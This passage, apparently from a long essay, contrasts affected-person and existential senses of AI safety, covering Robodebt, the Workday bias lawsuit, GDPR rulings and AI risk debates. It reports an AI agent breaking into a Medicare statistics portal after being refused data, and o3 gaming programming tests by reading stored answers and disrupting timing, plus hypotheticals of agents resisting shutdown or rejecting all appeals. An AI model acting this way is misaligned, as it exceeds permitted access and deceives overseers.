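Recipients then had to prove that they owed nothing. The inquiry, as quoted in JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023), found that the department did nothing to investigate discrepancies before demanding explanations, and that some people undoubtedly paid money they did not owe because they could not show otherwise. The scheme covered payments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's financial regulator, so people might need payslips from jobs they had left years before. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice,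 requiring urgent reform* adds that the letters did not explain why or how a debt had arisen and, for certain periods, did not include a telephone number.

Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, according to *Accountability and justice*, a report calling for an inquiry into the scheme. It pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a higher figure of more than 500,000 victims. It also quotes the inquiry's conclusion that the scheme was “neither fair nor legal” and made many people feel like criminals.

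A court ruling stopped the Robodebt scheme after public criticism had failed to. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* records heavy criticism by the end of 2016, three years before the government gave up relying on averaging alone. The New Daily (2023) reports that officials ignored serious questions and advice about the scheme's legality. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and in 2020 the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement with the victims. It also decided to cancel all debts based on averaging.

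Robodebt is a difficult case for anyone who would limit AI safety to sophisticated technology. A spreadsheet could have done the arithmetic, but the scheme hurt people in the same way a faulty learning system would have. Whether someone checks the result matters more to the people subject to a decision than how the software produced it.

### Language models and hiring software

Newer systems can also read and write free text, so they can influence decisions that officials used to base on their own notes. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Sam Rickman (2025) took the case notes of 617 people receiving adult social care in England, created versions that differed only in the person's gender, and had language models summarise them. Google's Gemma used words such as “disabled” and “complex” more often for men, while Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference.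 A social worker who relied on Gemma's summaries might judge that a woman needed less help than a man with the same record. The results show a risk that councils should test for, but Rickman did not use the newest models or measure whether the summaries changed the care people received.

Companies have used screening software in hiring for longer, and one lawsuit could determine how American courts treat it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with disabilities, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He says employers using its tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs, in several cases within hours of his application (Infobae, *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA*, 2026). The case involves three functions: comparing the skills on a résumé with those in a job advertisement, scoring how well an application fits the job, and searching an employer's records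 for past candidates to suggest. Workday says most of its customers never used the skills comparison.

The applicants rely on a legal theory called disparate impact, which does not require them to prove that anyone intended to discriminate, as lawyers explain in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. They are trying to show that the tools produce significantly worse results for protected groups, such as older or disabled applicants. Workday denies the accusations. Its spokesperson told ITPro, in *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, that customers keep full control of hiring and that the tools assess only job qualifications. The health algorithm did not use race either, so this defence does not rule out a biased result. The applicants also claim that the software uses indirect signs, such as gaps in employment, which could disadvantage people who have been ill. Judge Rita Lin has allowed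 that claim to proceed.

In May 2025, Judge Lin let the age discrimination claim against Workday proceed for a provisional group, which more than 15,000 people have since joined. Workday had stated that employers using its tools rejected 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period (Law and the Workplace, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, 2025). The company objected that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that “allegedly widespread discrimination” was no reason to withhold notice from them (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*). In June 2026, she rejected Workday's argument that California's anti-discrimination laws do not protect out-of-state applicants for out-of-state jobs (Insurance Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026).

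In September 2026, applicants asked Judge Lin to certify a class action against Workday that could include millions of people. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and also asked her to dissolve the existing group pursuing age discrimination claims. It argues that each employer sets up the software differently and makes its own decisions, and that nobody has shown that its tools assessed most of the applications. Lin plans a hearing for March 2027.

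No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone, but the case is evidence of how hard it is to find out. *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent pas intenter d'action collective*, a Reuters article published by Boursorama, reports that few lawsuits have been filed over such tools, and that experts think one reason may be that many applicants do not know employers use them.

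### What protection consists of

Protection starts before an agency uses a system on anyone. Testers should check whether the program's results match what the agency cares about, and do so separately for each group of people. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias only because they had records of illness as well as cost. A test can also be very simple. Trying Robodebt's rule on ten people with seasonal jobs and known earnings would have made the flaw obvious.

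Once the system is in use, people need to be told that a program helped make a decision about them. They also need an explanation specific enough to act on. If a rejected applicant is told “We recorded no qualification in accounting” rather than just “Your application did not meet our criteria,” she can send the certificate that the software missed.

Organisations can fake human review more easily than any other safeguard. To review a decision properly, a person needs time, the original evidence and the authority to overturn the result. The screening experiment and the case of the hospital's doctors both suggest that adding a reviewer may change little. Varshney and Alemzadeh discuss a partial remedy called the reject option, in which a model makes no prediction when its confidence is low and the case goes to a person instead. They warn that a model's confidence can be misleadingly high for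 cases unlike any in its training data, so they would always send rare cases to a person.

An appeal lets the person subject to a decision start a review herself, ideally by an official who had no part in the first decision. It protects her best if her payments continue during the review and the agency has to prove its accusation. Some fraudsters would receive money for longer as a result, but in the base-rate example, 84 per cent of the people who would otherwise lose their income immediately are innocent.

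Compensation is for the mistakes that other safeguards fail to prevent. Refunding what someone paid on a false debt does not undo an eviction or a year of anxiety. The prospect of paying for such losses also gives an agency a reason to test its software properly.

Officials can also be prejudiced, inconsistent or tired, while a program applies the same rule every time, so these problems don't mean that officials should go back to deciding everything alone. In the hospital study, ranking patients by predicted illness would have brought more Black patients into the programme than the doctors did, so the hospital could have made better use of software by changing what it predicted.

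### What European data protection law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, turns some of these safeguards into rights. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. When an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, it must let the person obtain human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision.

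The word “solely” seemed to leave a large gap, because a credit agency could say that it only calculated a score, while the bank could say that one of its employees made the decision. The EU Court of Justice addressed this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score, and the agency would not disclose how it had weighed the person's data. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank “draws strongly” on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had no effective protection, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

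By the same reasoning, a welfare agency could not easily avoid Article 22 by having a clerk sign whatever the program proposed. But the court did not say exactly how much reliance counts as "drawing strongly", and the article does not apply if officials really examine each case. A national law can also authorise a fully automated system. Article 22 would therefore not have banned a Dutch or Australian benefits program outright.

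The court clarified the right to an explanation in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how the company had used her personal data to reach its result. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the outcome might be. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

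Other laws, including the EU AI Act and several laws in US states, add further duties for those who build and use such systems.

### Whether this counts as safety

Varshney and Alemzadeh give the most careful argument that these protections are a matter of safety. They apply a general definition from engineering to machine learning. Under this definition, safety means reducing both the risk and the uncertainty of unwanted outcomes severe enough to count as harms.

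Risk here is the expected cost of a program's mistakes, which they write as

R(*h*) = E[L(*h*(X), Y)].

A program uses information X about a person to make a prediction *h*(X) of the truth Y. Developers usually train it to minimize the average of L, a penalty for the difference between *h*(X) and Y. But L often measures only error, and may treat every wrong accusation alike. A stopped payment harms a family without savings much more than someone with £20,000 in the bank, so a realistic L would have to depend on the person as well as the mistake.

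Uncertainty means that nobody knows the probabilities. The training data may come from a different population or include nobody like the person awaiting a decision. A low average error does not reassure that person, because it is weak evidence of how the system will perform on cases the developers never saw.

Varshney and Alemzadeh apply the definition to decisions about parole, medical treatment and loans, as well as to machines that can physically injure someone, because a wrong decision can do immediate and serious damage to a person's life. They also treat fairness as a kind of safety margin, like the extra strength in a bridge. Under one rule they suggest, the risk of harm to a protected group may be at most 5/4 of the risk to everyone else. For example, if a fraud program wrongly stopped payments to 4 per cent of other claimants, it could do so to no more than 5 per cent of the protected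 group.

They do not regard a spam filter that loses an important email as a safety problem, or an advertising system that shows someone worse-paid jobs, since the damage is delayed and only hypothetical. Buolamwini would probably object to the second example. She borrows the term “structural violence” from the sociologist Johan Galtung for the ways institutions stop people from meeting their basic needs, and writes that AI systems “can kill us slowly”. Her objection is to where they set the limit, and they could answer it by counting delayed harms when there is good evidence for them.

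A more fundamental objection is that a decision can wrong people without harming them. An agency might correctly refuse a man's claim because he earns too much, and then refuse to tell him why. He has lost no money he was entitled to. Or a company might reject a woman because of her race after it had already filled the job, and she might find a better job the next day. Both have a legitimate complaint, but neither seems to have suffered a severe harm.

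Courts recognise complaints of this kind. In the Workday case, Judge Lin did not require the applicants to be equally qualified or to have had similar experiences. Their common injury was being “denied the right to compete on equal footing with other candidates”, which can happen to people who would never have got the job. The Austrian customer had a right to an explanation even though she had lost only a €10 phone contract.

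Defenders of the safety view can reply that unfairness and secrecy make harm more likely. For example, a claimant who knows why the program flagged her can show that it was wrong before she loses her flat. This is true, and it is a good reason for engineers to build explanations and appeals into their systems. But it makes the claimant's right to an explanation depend on how useful the explanation is. If an agency could show that explanations prevented no errors, this argument would give it no reason to provide them, even though people whose claims it refused would still deserve to know why.

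Another reply is to widen the idea of harm to include every insult and unfairness. This is partly reasonable, since Robodebt's victims suffered when their government treated them as cheats, whether or not they lost money. But if every injustice counts as harm, the claim that injustice is a safety problem becomes true by definition. The wider definition may also hide who is to blame. Bristow and colleagues think it euphemistic to call a biased decision about someone's job or credit a mere “misalignment”, and “safety problem” could likewise make discrimination sound like a fault in a machine.

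"Safety" therefore describes much of the adviser's work at the welfare agency well. Wrongly stopped payments are serious harms, and testing, review and appeals reduce their number. She also has duties that counting harms would miss, such as giving honest reasons and treating claimants as equals. Even Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition, which covers preventing any kind of harm from AI, does not include those duties when breaking them harms nobody.

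## What separates the two meanings, and why near-term and long-term are poor labels

Many people would distinguish the welfare adviser from the researcher who studies loss of control by time, calling her work near-term and the researcher's long-term. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that these labels run together four different choices about what to study:

- Capabilities: today's AI systems, or much more advanced ones.
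- Impacts: effects on society now, or effects much further into the future.
- Certainty: problems that people understand fairly well, or more speculative ones.
- Extremity: effects of any size, or mainly very large ones.

Each choice is a matter of degree, and writers easily slip from one to another. Prunkl and Whittlestone cite a guide to AI policy in which Miles Brundage defined near-term issues as those society is already dealing with. He defined long-term issues by AI's capability instead, as those that arise only, or to a much greater extent, once AI is far more advanced. Online fraud could fit both definitions, since criminals already use AI to imitate people's voices and could do much more with better systems.

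Only capabilities and impacts are directly about time. Certainty and extremity are better understood as reasons for choosing a subject. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, because he didn't see how anyone could work productively on the problem. Someone else might agree that the subject is speculative but study it anyway because the harm could be so large. That person and Ng would disagree even if both expected advanced AI in the same year.

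Mixing up these choices has led people to mistake what they disagree about. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the danger now.

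### Capabilities plotted against impacts

To separate the two choices that concern time, Prunkl and Whittlestone draw a plot. AI becomes more capable from left to right, and its impacts lie further in the future from bottom to top. Here is one issue for each quarter:

| | Today's AI | Much more advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Effects far into the future** | Software that monitors employees all day gradually changes what people expect to keep private | AI systems take control and people never regain it |
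| **Immediate effects** | A fraud program stops a claimant's payment | An agent that can do most office work costs thousands of people their jobs within a month |

"Near-term" and "long-term" suggest only the bottom left and the top right, leaving the other two quarters without a name, although people work there too. Prunkl and Whittlestone place the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, at the bottom left and Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI across the whole top half. They put most of their own research at the top left because others had neglected it. That research includes the question of whether injustices from today's algorithms could make inequality irreversible.

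The plot also has a weakness, because its vertical axis has to show both when an effect begins and how long it lasts. If AI killed everyone next year, the effect would belong at the bottom by start date but at the top by duration.

### Differences that matter more than time

The affected-person sense usually concerns someone identifiable, such as a claimant, who can complain and explain what the program got wrong. The existential sense concerns humanity as a whole, including people not yet born, who cannot complain. This difference changes how people weigh gains against losses. If a program pays 999 claimants faster but wrongly cuts off one, the agency still owes that person her money and an explanation. Extinction would harm everyone at once, so researchers mostly ask how likely it is and how to make it less likely.

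People also disagree about whether they owe more to the living than to future generations, and about whether to help the worst off first. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that such moral disagreements may help explain why the field has divided. But these beliefs don't determine which kind of safety to work on. Extinction would kill the living, including the poor, so someone who cared only about people alive today could still make preventing it her priority if she thought it likely in her lifetime.

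Another difference is whether anyone can undo the harm. An agency can repay money it wrongly withheld, while an existential catastrophe is permanent by definition. Many harms to individuals are also permanent, as when a triage program sends a seriously ill patient home and she dies. But the hospital's staff can still correct the program before the next patient arrives.

The two kinds of harm differ in which remedies can work. Appeals and compensation come after a decision, and they need a person who can still use them and a court or official who can overrule the system. If people lost control of an AI system, there might be neither. Protection against existential catastrophe therefore depends on measures taken beforehand, such as testing systems before release, restricting what they can access and keeping the means to shut them down.

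Testing serves both aims, but achieving one does not achieve the other. An AI company could keep its models under perfect control while its customers used them to refuse loans unfairly. Even if a welfare agency offered every claimant an excellent appeal, a laboratory elsewhere could still lose control of a far more capable system.

### How the time labels mislead

Like Krueger, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to calling existential risk "long-term". In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) recalls that as late as 2021, people tended to think that AI capable of rivalling humanity for control was decades away. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 analysis, which Häggström considers the most ambitious of that period, gave a median estimate of about 30 years. By 2024 many estimates were below ten years, and they seemed to be shorter nearer Silicon Valley. He proposes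 dropping both the near-term and long-term labels. The warnings of September 2026 about extinction within a decade make "long-term" even less suitable.

Those forecasts may turn out to be wrong. But people who hear the danger called long-term may conclude that preparing for it can wait.

"Near-term" misleads in the opposite direction, because the harms it describes can last for decades. If a bank wrongly refuses a man a mortgage at 30, he may still be renting at 70, with no house to leave to his children. Bias in an institution can last even longer. When investigators act on the results of a fraud-detection program that is biased against one district, their findings go into the data for the next program, so the bias could outlast both the original software and the officials who bought it.

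Someone concerned with the whole of humanity's future could reply, correctly, that 40 years is short on that scale. But then her concern is whether humanity could ever recover, which "existential" describes better than any word about time.

### The OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents released in parliament. The agent, an internal system without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, had the task of researching medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June it turned to the portal, which the agency Services Australia runs, and found a way to make the server carry out instructions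 without a password. It read parts of the program files and settings and created a small test file.

According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026), the agent also copied unpublished health statistics, which were totals with no personal information. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records.

Nobody noticed the break-in for almost two months. OpenAI found it during a review of past activity in August, and on 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for tips from the public. Staff first looked at the message almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about it after nine days. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the incident unacceptable, criticised OpenAI's delay and wanted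 to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach. The incident may have been the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

The affected-person sense hardly covers this incident, because the agent made no decision about anyone and investigators have not found that it exposed any patient's data. If it had exposed any, those patients would have deserved to be told and perhaps compensated.

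In the existential sense of AI safety, the incident matters as a warning. The agent was refused the data and got it another way, which would be very dangerous in a system much better at hacking and hiding. However, it was looking for statistics, and nothing in the published account suggests that it sought lasting power. OpenAI also had time to respond. Its strategy chief told a parliamentary committee in October that an alarm now sounds if a model under test uses the internet in an unexpected way. He said the alarm had allowed the company to report another intrusion, in New South Wales, within 48 hours.

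The government's planned remedies also fit the existential sense better. In November it accepted all the recommendations from a review of the breach. Albanese said these included mandatory reporting of "misaligned behaviour or cyber incidents", according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) also lists a new safety regulator and independent checks of frontier models. These measures could catch a dangerous agent earlier, but they would do little for a claimant whose payment had stopped.

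They are also less definite than they sound. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review asks officials to consider reporting requirements but does not create any. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law. It also reports that the police had not investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime, so the legal position remains untested.

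### A weapon, a chatbot and a benefits agent

An autonomous weapon that selects a human target makes an automated decision about a person. Suppose a drone mistakes a farmer carrying a pipe for a soldier with a rocket launcher. The farmer is in much the same position as a wrongly accused claimant, except that an appeal can't help him once the drone has killed him. The affected-person sense covers him, but only safeguards that work before the drone fires can save him, such as testing, limits on where commanders may use the drone, and an operator with time to stop the attack.

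A drone that kills the soldier it was built to kill has worked as designed. Whether the killing was justified is a question of ethics and the laws of war, and making the drone more accurate would not settle it. The existential sense of "AI safety" applies in rarer cases, such as if an AI system that had escaped human control also commanded much of the world's weapons.

The affected-person sense also covers a lonely teenager whom a chatbot encourages to hurt herself. She is the chatbot's user, and it makes no decision about her, but an AI system in use is still harming an identifiable person. Because she has no decision to appeal, she needs developers to test how the chatbot responds to people in distress, and she needs the chatbot to guide her to human help. A legal duty of care might give companies a stronger reason to provide both. GovTech Review's *Government's AI safety priorities announced*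 (2026) lists a digital duty of care among the Australian government's priorities.

The existential sense does not cover the chatbot. Even if such conversations led to many deaths, humanity's future would be intact.

The hardest case is a general-purpose agent that runs a country's entire benefits system. It would read applications, make payments, investigate fraud and answer appeals. Services Australia's *How we use Artificial Intelligence* describes far more modest present uses, such as grouping survey answers by theme and checking whether an uploaded document has missing pages.

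The affected-person sense would cover everyone whose income depended on the agent. Robodebt gives some idea of the scale. It used only simple arithmetic, but the figures in the Australian Government's response to the Robodebt inquiry add up to about 1.15 million reviews of welfare recipients. The response also notes that the institutional checks that should have stopped the scheme failed. An agent that handled appeals would be one of those checks. If officials rewarded it for clearing the backlog, it could do so by rejecting every appeal.

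Claimants might not even know that the agent existed. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* describes a review of 23 Australian agencies authorised to use automated decision-making, of which only 17 per cent disclosed that they used it.

A faulty benefits agent in one country would not destroy humanity's future. The existential sense would become relevant if officials could no longer pay benefits without the agent, similar agents ran armies and banks in many countries, and those agents resisted correction. The government would then need both kinds of remedy. Claimants would need an appeal to someone who did not depend on the agent, and the agency would need staff who could switch the agent off and keep the payments going.

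The Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024), from a Senate inquiry into AI, recommended that the law explicitly list general-purpose models among high-risk uses of AI. That would cover the benefits agent, but it might also cover the same model when it only sorts survey answers. The danger depends on both what the model can do and what officials allow it to do.

### Harms that neither sense covers well

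Some very large harms fit neither sense neatly. A cyberattack could, for example, close hospitals and kill many patients but leave humanity able to recover. The affected-person sense covers these patients if it includes every harm from AI in use, but its usual remedies would not help them, because nobody made a decision about them that they could appeal. Testing for dangerous abilities before release, which is typical of work on existential risk, would help more.

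Other harms are spread so thinly that victims are hard to identify. Häggström lists deepfakes' threat to democracy and AI's carbon footprint among the concerns of AI ethics. If a fake video changes a few thousand votes, the election is slightly worse for everyone in the country, but no voter can show what she personally lost. The existential sense would cover this only if the damage became permanent. The Medicare break-in is similarly hard to classify, because its clearest victim was a government agency rather than a person.

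### AI ethics, alignment and AI security

In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson took leave from his university to work on AI safety at OpenAI. In a talk that November, he admitted that a few months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant roughly the same thing. Then he learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström considers this exaggerated, though partly true. He says the fields differ mostly in emphasis, with AI safety mainly about existential risk and AI ethics about problems of present-day systems, such as bias, privacy and intellectual property. The boundary is blurred, especially in research on large language models.

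Häggström's division follows partly from his choice to use "AI safety" in the existential sense. Ethics can also cover more than he assigns to it. How much extinction risk a company should be allowed to impose on people without their consent is a moral question, and an engineer cannot answer it by measuring the risk more precisely.

Alignment is one means of achieving safety. The agent that put a bucket over its head was misaligned, but it was too weak to do any damage. An aligned system can do great harm if its designers want the wrong thing. Robodebt's software, for example, did what officials had asked. Häggström reports a growing feeling among people who work on AI safety that even solving alignment will not be enough, and that the development of more capable AI may also have to slow down.

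AI security is about deliberate attacks. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* explains how it differs from safety using a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line might corrupt the message, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number calculated from its contents, and Bob repeats the calculation to see whether anything has changed. This safety measure fails against someone who alters the message on purpose, because the attacker can calculate a new checksum too. For security, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key, even though the damage to the message may be identical in both cases.

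*AI Safety vs. AI Security* defines safety as avoiding unintended harm to individuals, environments or institutions, including bias, psychological harm and threats to humanity's existence. This definition covers both the affected-person and existential senses. Security also matters to both. An attacker could tamper with a fraud-detection program's training data so that it accuses innocent people, or steal a frontier model and remove its safeguards.

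The Medicare break-in is hard to classify by intention. For OpenAI it was a safety failure, since nobody at the company wanted the agent to break in. Services Australia had to treat it as a security breach, although there was no human attacker. Similarly, if a teenager deliberately gets round the chatbot's filter, an engineer might classify that as an attack, even though the teenager is the person who needs protection.

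The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* defines safety more broadly, to include preventing malicious use. That makes such cases easier to classify but narrows the distinction between safety and security.

### Why the senses do not match the communities

Researchers have tried to measure how separate the safety and ethics communities are, but we cannot tell which sense of "AI safety" a person's work serves from the community they belong to. Häggström writes that he has long aspired to work in both fields, although most of his contributions are on existential risk. Prunkl described most of her research as concerning the lasting effects of near- to medium-term AI while she worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which was best known for studying existential risk.

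Governments also use both senses. In July 2026, Australian ministers published a list of AI "safety priorities". The legal scholar Henry Fraser notes that the list included safety at work, surveillance pricing (charging people different prices based on their personal data) and a framework for the government's own automated decisions. All of these belong to the affected-person sense.

Earlier that month, Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science and technology, had told a forum on AI safety that powerful models were already "cheating, deceiving, going their own way" (Weatherall, 2026, *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*). His examples are closer to the concerns of people who study loss of control. Australia's new AI Safety Institute is supposed to work on both kinds of concern. It will test emerging AI capabilities and help regulators uphold legal standards of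 fairness and transparency, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*.

The double meaning can also cause misunderstandings. The Australian Government's April 2026 reply to the Senate inquiry used the heading "Keep Australians safe" for a commitment to safeguard people's rights and protect them from harm. Jay, the director of the Sydney AI Safety Space, objected in *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report* that the government was ignoring the physical dangers of AI and the risks from advanced systems. The government could keep its promise to protect people's rights without answering that objection.

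## How present harms and existential risk are connected

Present harms from AI and the risk of extinction call for partly different remedies, but they may be related. Both may result from how people build AI systems or from how companies and governments behave. Present harms might also weaken society until it could no longer recover from a disaster, and work on today's systems might teach people how to handle more dangerous ones.

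In May 2023 more than 100 AI professors, along with other academics and company executives, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Jan Brauner and Alan Chan had volunteered to help write the statement and collect signatures, and the complaint they heard most often was that it distracted people from harms AI was already causing. Brauner and Chan (2023) replied in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an essay for TIME, that present harms and extinction risk both arise because nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably behave as intended, and because competition and weak accountability lead organisations to use AI anyway.

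### Systems that pursue a proxy

Brauner and Chan's main technical example is the hospital algorithm that predicted the cost of patients' care as a proxy for their medical need. Critch and Krueger quote a 1960 example from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who imagined a bottle factory programmed to produce as much as possible. The owner could go bankrupt, with a huge stock of bottles he cannot sell, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

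Bostrom's best-known thought experiment has the same structure. Someone tells a superintelligent machine to make as many paperclips as it can. The machine kills everyone to prevent people from switching it off and to use their bodies as raw material. In each example, the designers chose a quantity that usually goes along with what they want, and the system kept pursuing that quantity even when doing so no longer gave them what they wanted.

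Real systems also do this. In June 2025 the research group METR reported that OpenAI's model o3 had earned high scores on programming tests without doing the tasks. In one test, o3 had to write a program that did a certain calculation quickly. Its program instead looked up the answer that the scoring software had already worked out, and stopped that software from measuring the time properly. When METR asked o3 whether the user wanted this behaviour, it answered no.

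The hospital algorithm resembles o3 only to a limited extent. It predicted costs accurately and did nothing to change them. The fault was in the target its developers chose, and they could have chosen a better one using methods they already had, since the researchers who found the bias easily trained a model to predict illness. The algorithm is therefore a poor example of Brauner and Chan's claim that nobody knows how to make AI behave as intended. The program that o3 wrote interfered with the measurement itself. If METR had closed that loophole, it still would not have known how many others a capable model could find.

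Greater skill also affects the two cases differently. A more accurate forecast of costs would still have underestimated how ill Black patients were, but the error would have stayed about as large as the gap in spending. An agent that gets better at finding unexpected solutions has more ways to score well without doing what people want, and some of these could be far more harmful than anything its testers have seen.

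The hospital case also has a social side that no theory of alignment would remove, because somebody had to decide whether a programme for the sick should repeat the existing inequality in health spending.

The comparison is a useful warning to check whether a measure matches what people care about, especially in unusual cases. But correcting a hospital's scoring program does not teach a team how to control an agent. The two problems are the same only when they involve the same kind of system, as when a welfare agency uses a general-purpose agent and rewards it for clearing a backlog of appeals.

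### Competition, haste and weak accountability

Brauner and Chan argue that organisations have strong financial incentives to deploy AI without enough testing. They say that Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which then insulted and threatened users, and that the Dutch tax administration replaced human judgement with AI systems for efficiency. They expect the same incentives to lead organisations to choose general systems over narrow ones that would be easier to control, and to give AI more freedom to act without human approval.

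Critch and Krueger describe how such pressure could contribute to extinction. They imagine two teams racing to build powerful AI, each hoping that winning will bring wealth or power. Even if both understand the danger, each has a reason to move people from safety work to making its system more capable. The danger is “prepotent” AI, which would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and which no group of people could stop even if they all agreed to try. A team in a hurry is more likely to overlook that its system has become prepotent, and less likely to protect it from thieves.

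A catastrophe of this kind could happen without any single team building a prepotent system. In another of Critch and Krueger's scenarios, Group A runs a powerful system for managing machine-learning work online, which is not prepotent because it lacks one important ability. Group B then publishes an algorithm that provides the missing ability, and Group A's system finds and uses it. Neither group had made the combination safe, because neither had built it. Critch and Krueger compare this to countries that keep emitting carbon because each benefits from it. The Workday lawsuit involves a similar but smaller gap in responsibility, since the company says that employers make the hiring decisions, while applicants blame its software.

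Governments may also find it hard to hold the largest companies to account. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) describes Australia's 2021 proposal to make online platforms pay for the news they distribute. Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from Australia, before the parties reached an agreement. A government that struggles to make a company pay for news may struggle even more to make it delay a profitable model. But the companies did negotiate, so Australia had some power over them.

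Competition explains the Bing example much better than it explains the worst benefit scandals. Neither the Dutch tax administration nor Robodebt had competitors. In both cases, governments wanted to save money or catch fraud, and the schemes continued for years because courts, officials and politicians failed to stop them. The main thing these scandals share with a race between AI companies is weak accountability.

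Stronger accountability within one country would also do little about a race between countries. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, describes cooperation on AI as currently nearly impossible because of rapid geopolitical change, weak institutions and the imbalance between governments and companies. It argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain an industry in which so many of the largest firms are American. Lasting governance may therefore emerge only in response to a crisis. The Netherlands and Australia made reforms after their benefit scandals had seriously harmed people, but reform afterward would be impossible if the crisis were human extinction.

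### Kasirzadeh's two kinds of existential risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues that present harms could themselves make extinction more likely, which is a stronger claim than that the two have common causes. Kasirzadeh begins with the usual picture of an existential catastrophe as one overwhelming event. Ord, for example, describes it as “the decisive moment of human history”. She calls this the decisive hypothesis, the view that existential risk from AI is the possibility of abrupt, large-scale events that cause human extinction or an unrecoverable decline.

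Her alternative is the accumulative hypothesis, in which AI causes many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission matters little but the total can do permanent damage.

She uses systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a whole affect one another, to explain how small harms could add up in this way. A disturbance, such as a fault in one AI model, spreads to whatever depends on that model. It can grow as it spreads, either because other systems build on the faulty output or because the effects feed back into the original problem and make it worse. Beyond some threshold, one more small disturbance can change the whole system abruptly.

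Parts of this process are familiar from power grids, where the failure of one station can overload others, and from stock markets. Critch and Krueger mention the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which resulted from competing firms' use of trading algorithms. Kasirzadeh extends the analysis to economic, political and military systems. For instance, a government may increase surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance, weakening democratic institutions with each round.

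Her two hypotheses differ in several ways:

| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| **Source** | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems, each causing local disruption |
| **Spread** | Quickly through nearly everything | Along certain paths between particular systems |
| **Course** | Accelerates in one direction | Builds up slowly, perhaps with partial recoveries |
| **What to watch** | The development of the most advanced AI | Combined effects across many sectors |

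Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040, which she calls “the perfect storm MISTER”. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the scenario, deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use them together to attack power grids. People censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the world economy has split into rival blocs.

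In this scenario, a cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once, and billions of people lose electricity. Financial markets, already unstable, collapse. People riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks also start to fail. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. In Kasirzadeh's account, each problem might have been manageable alone, but together they could cause a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

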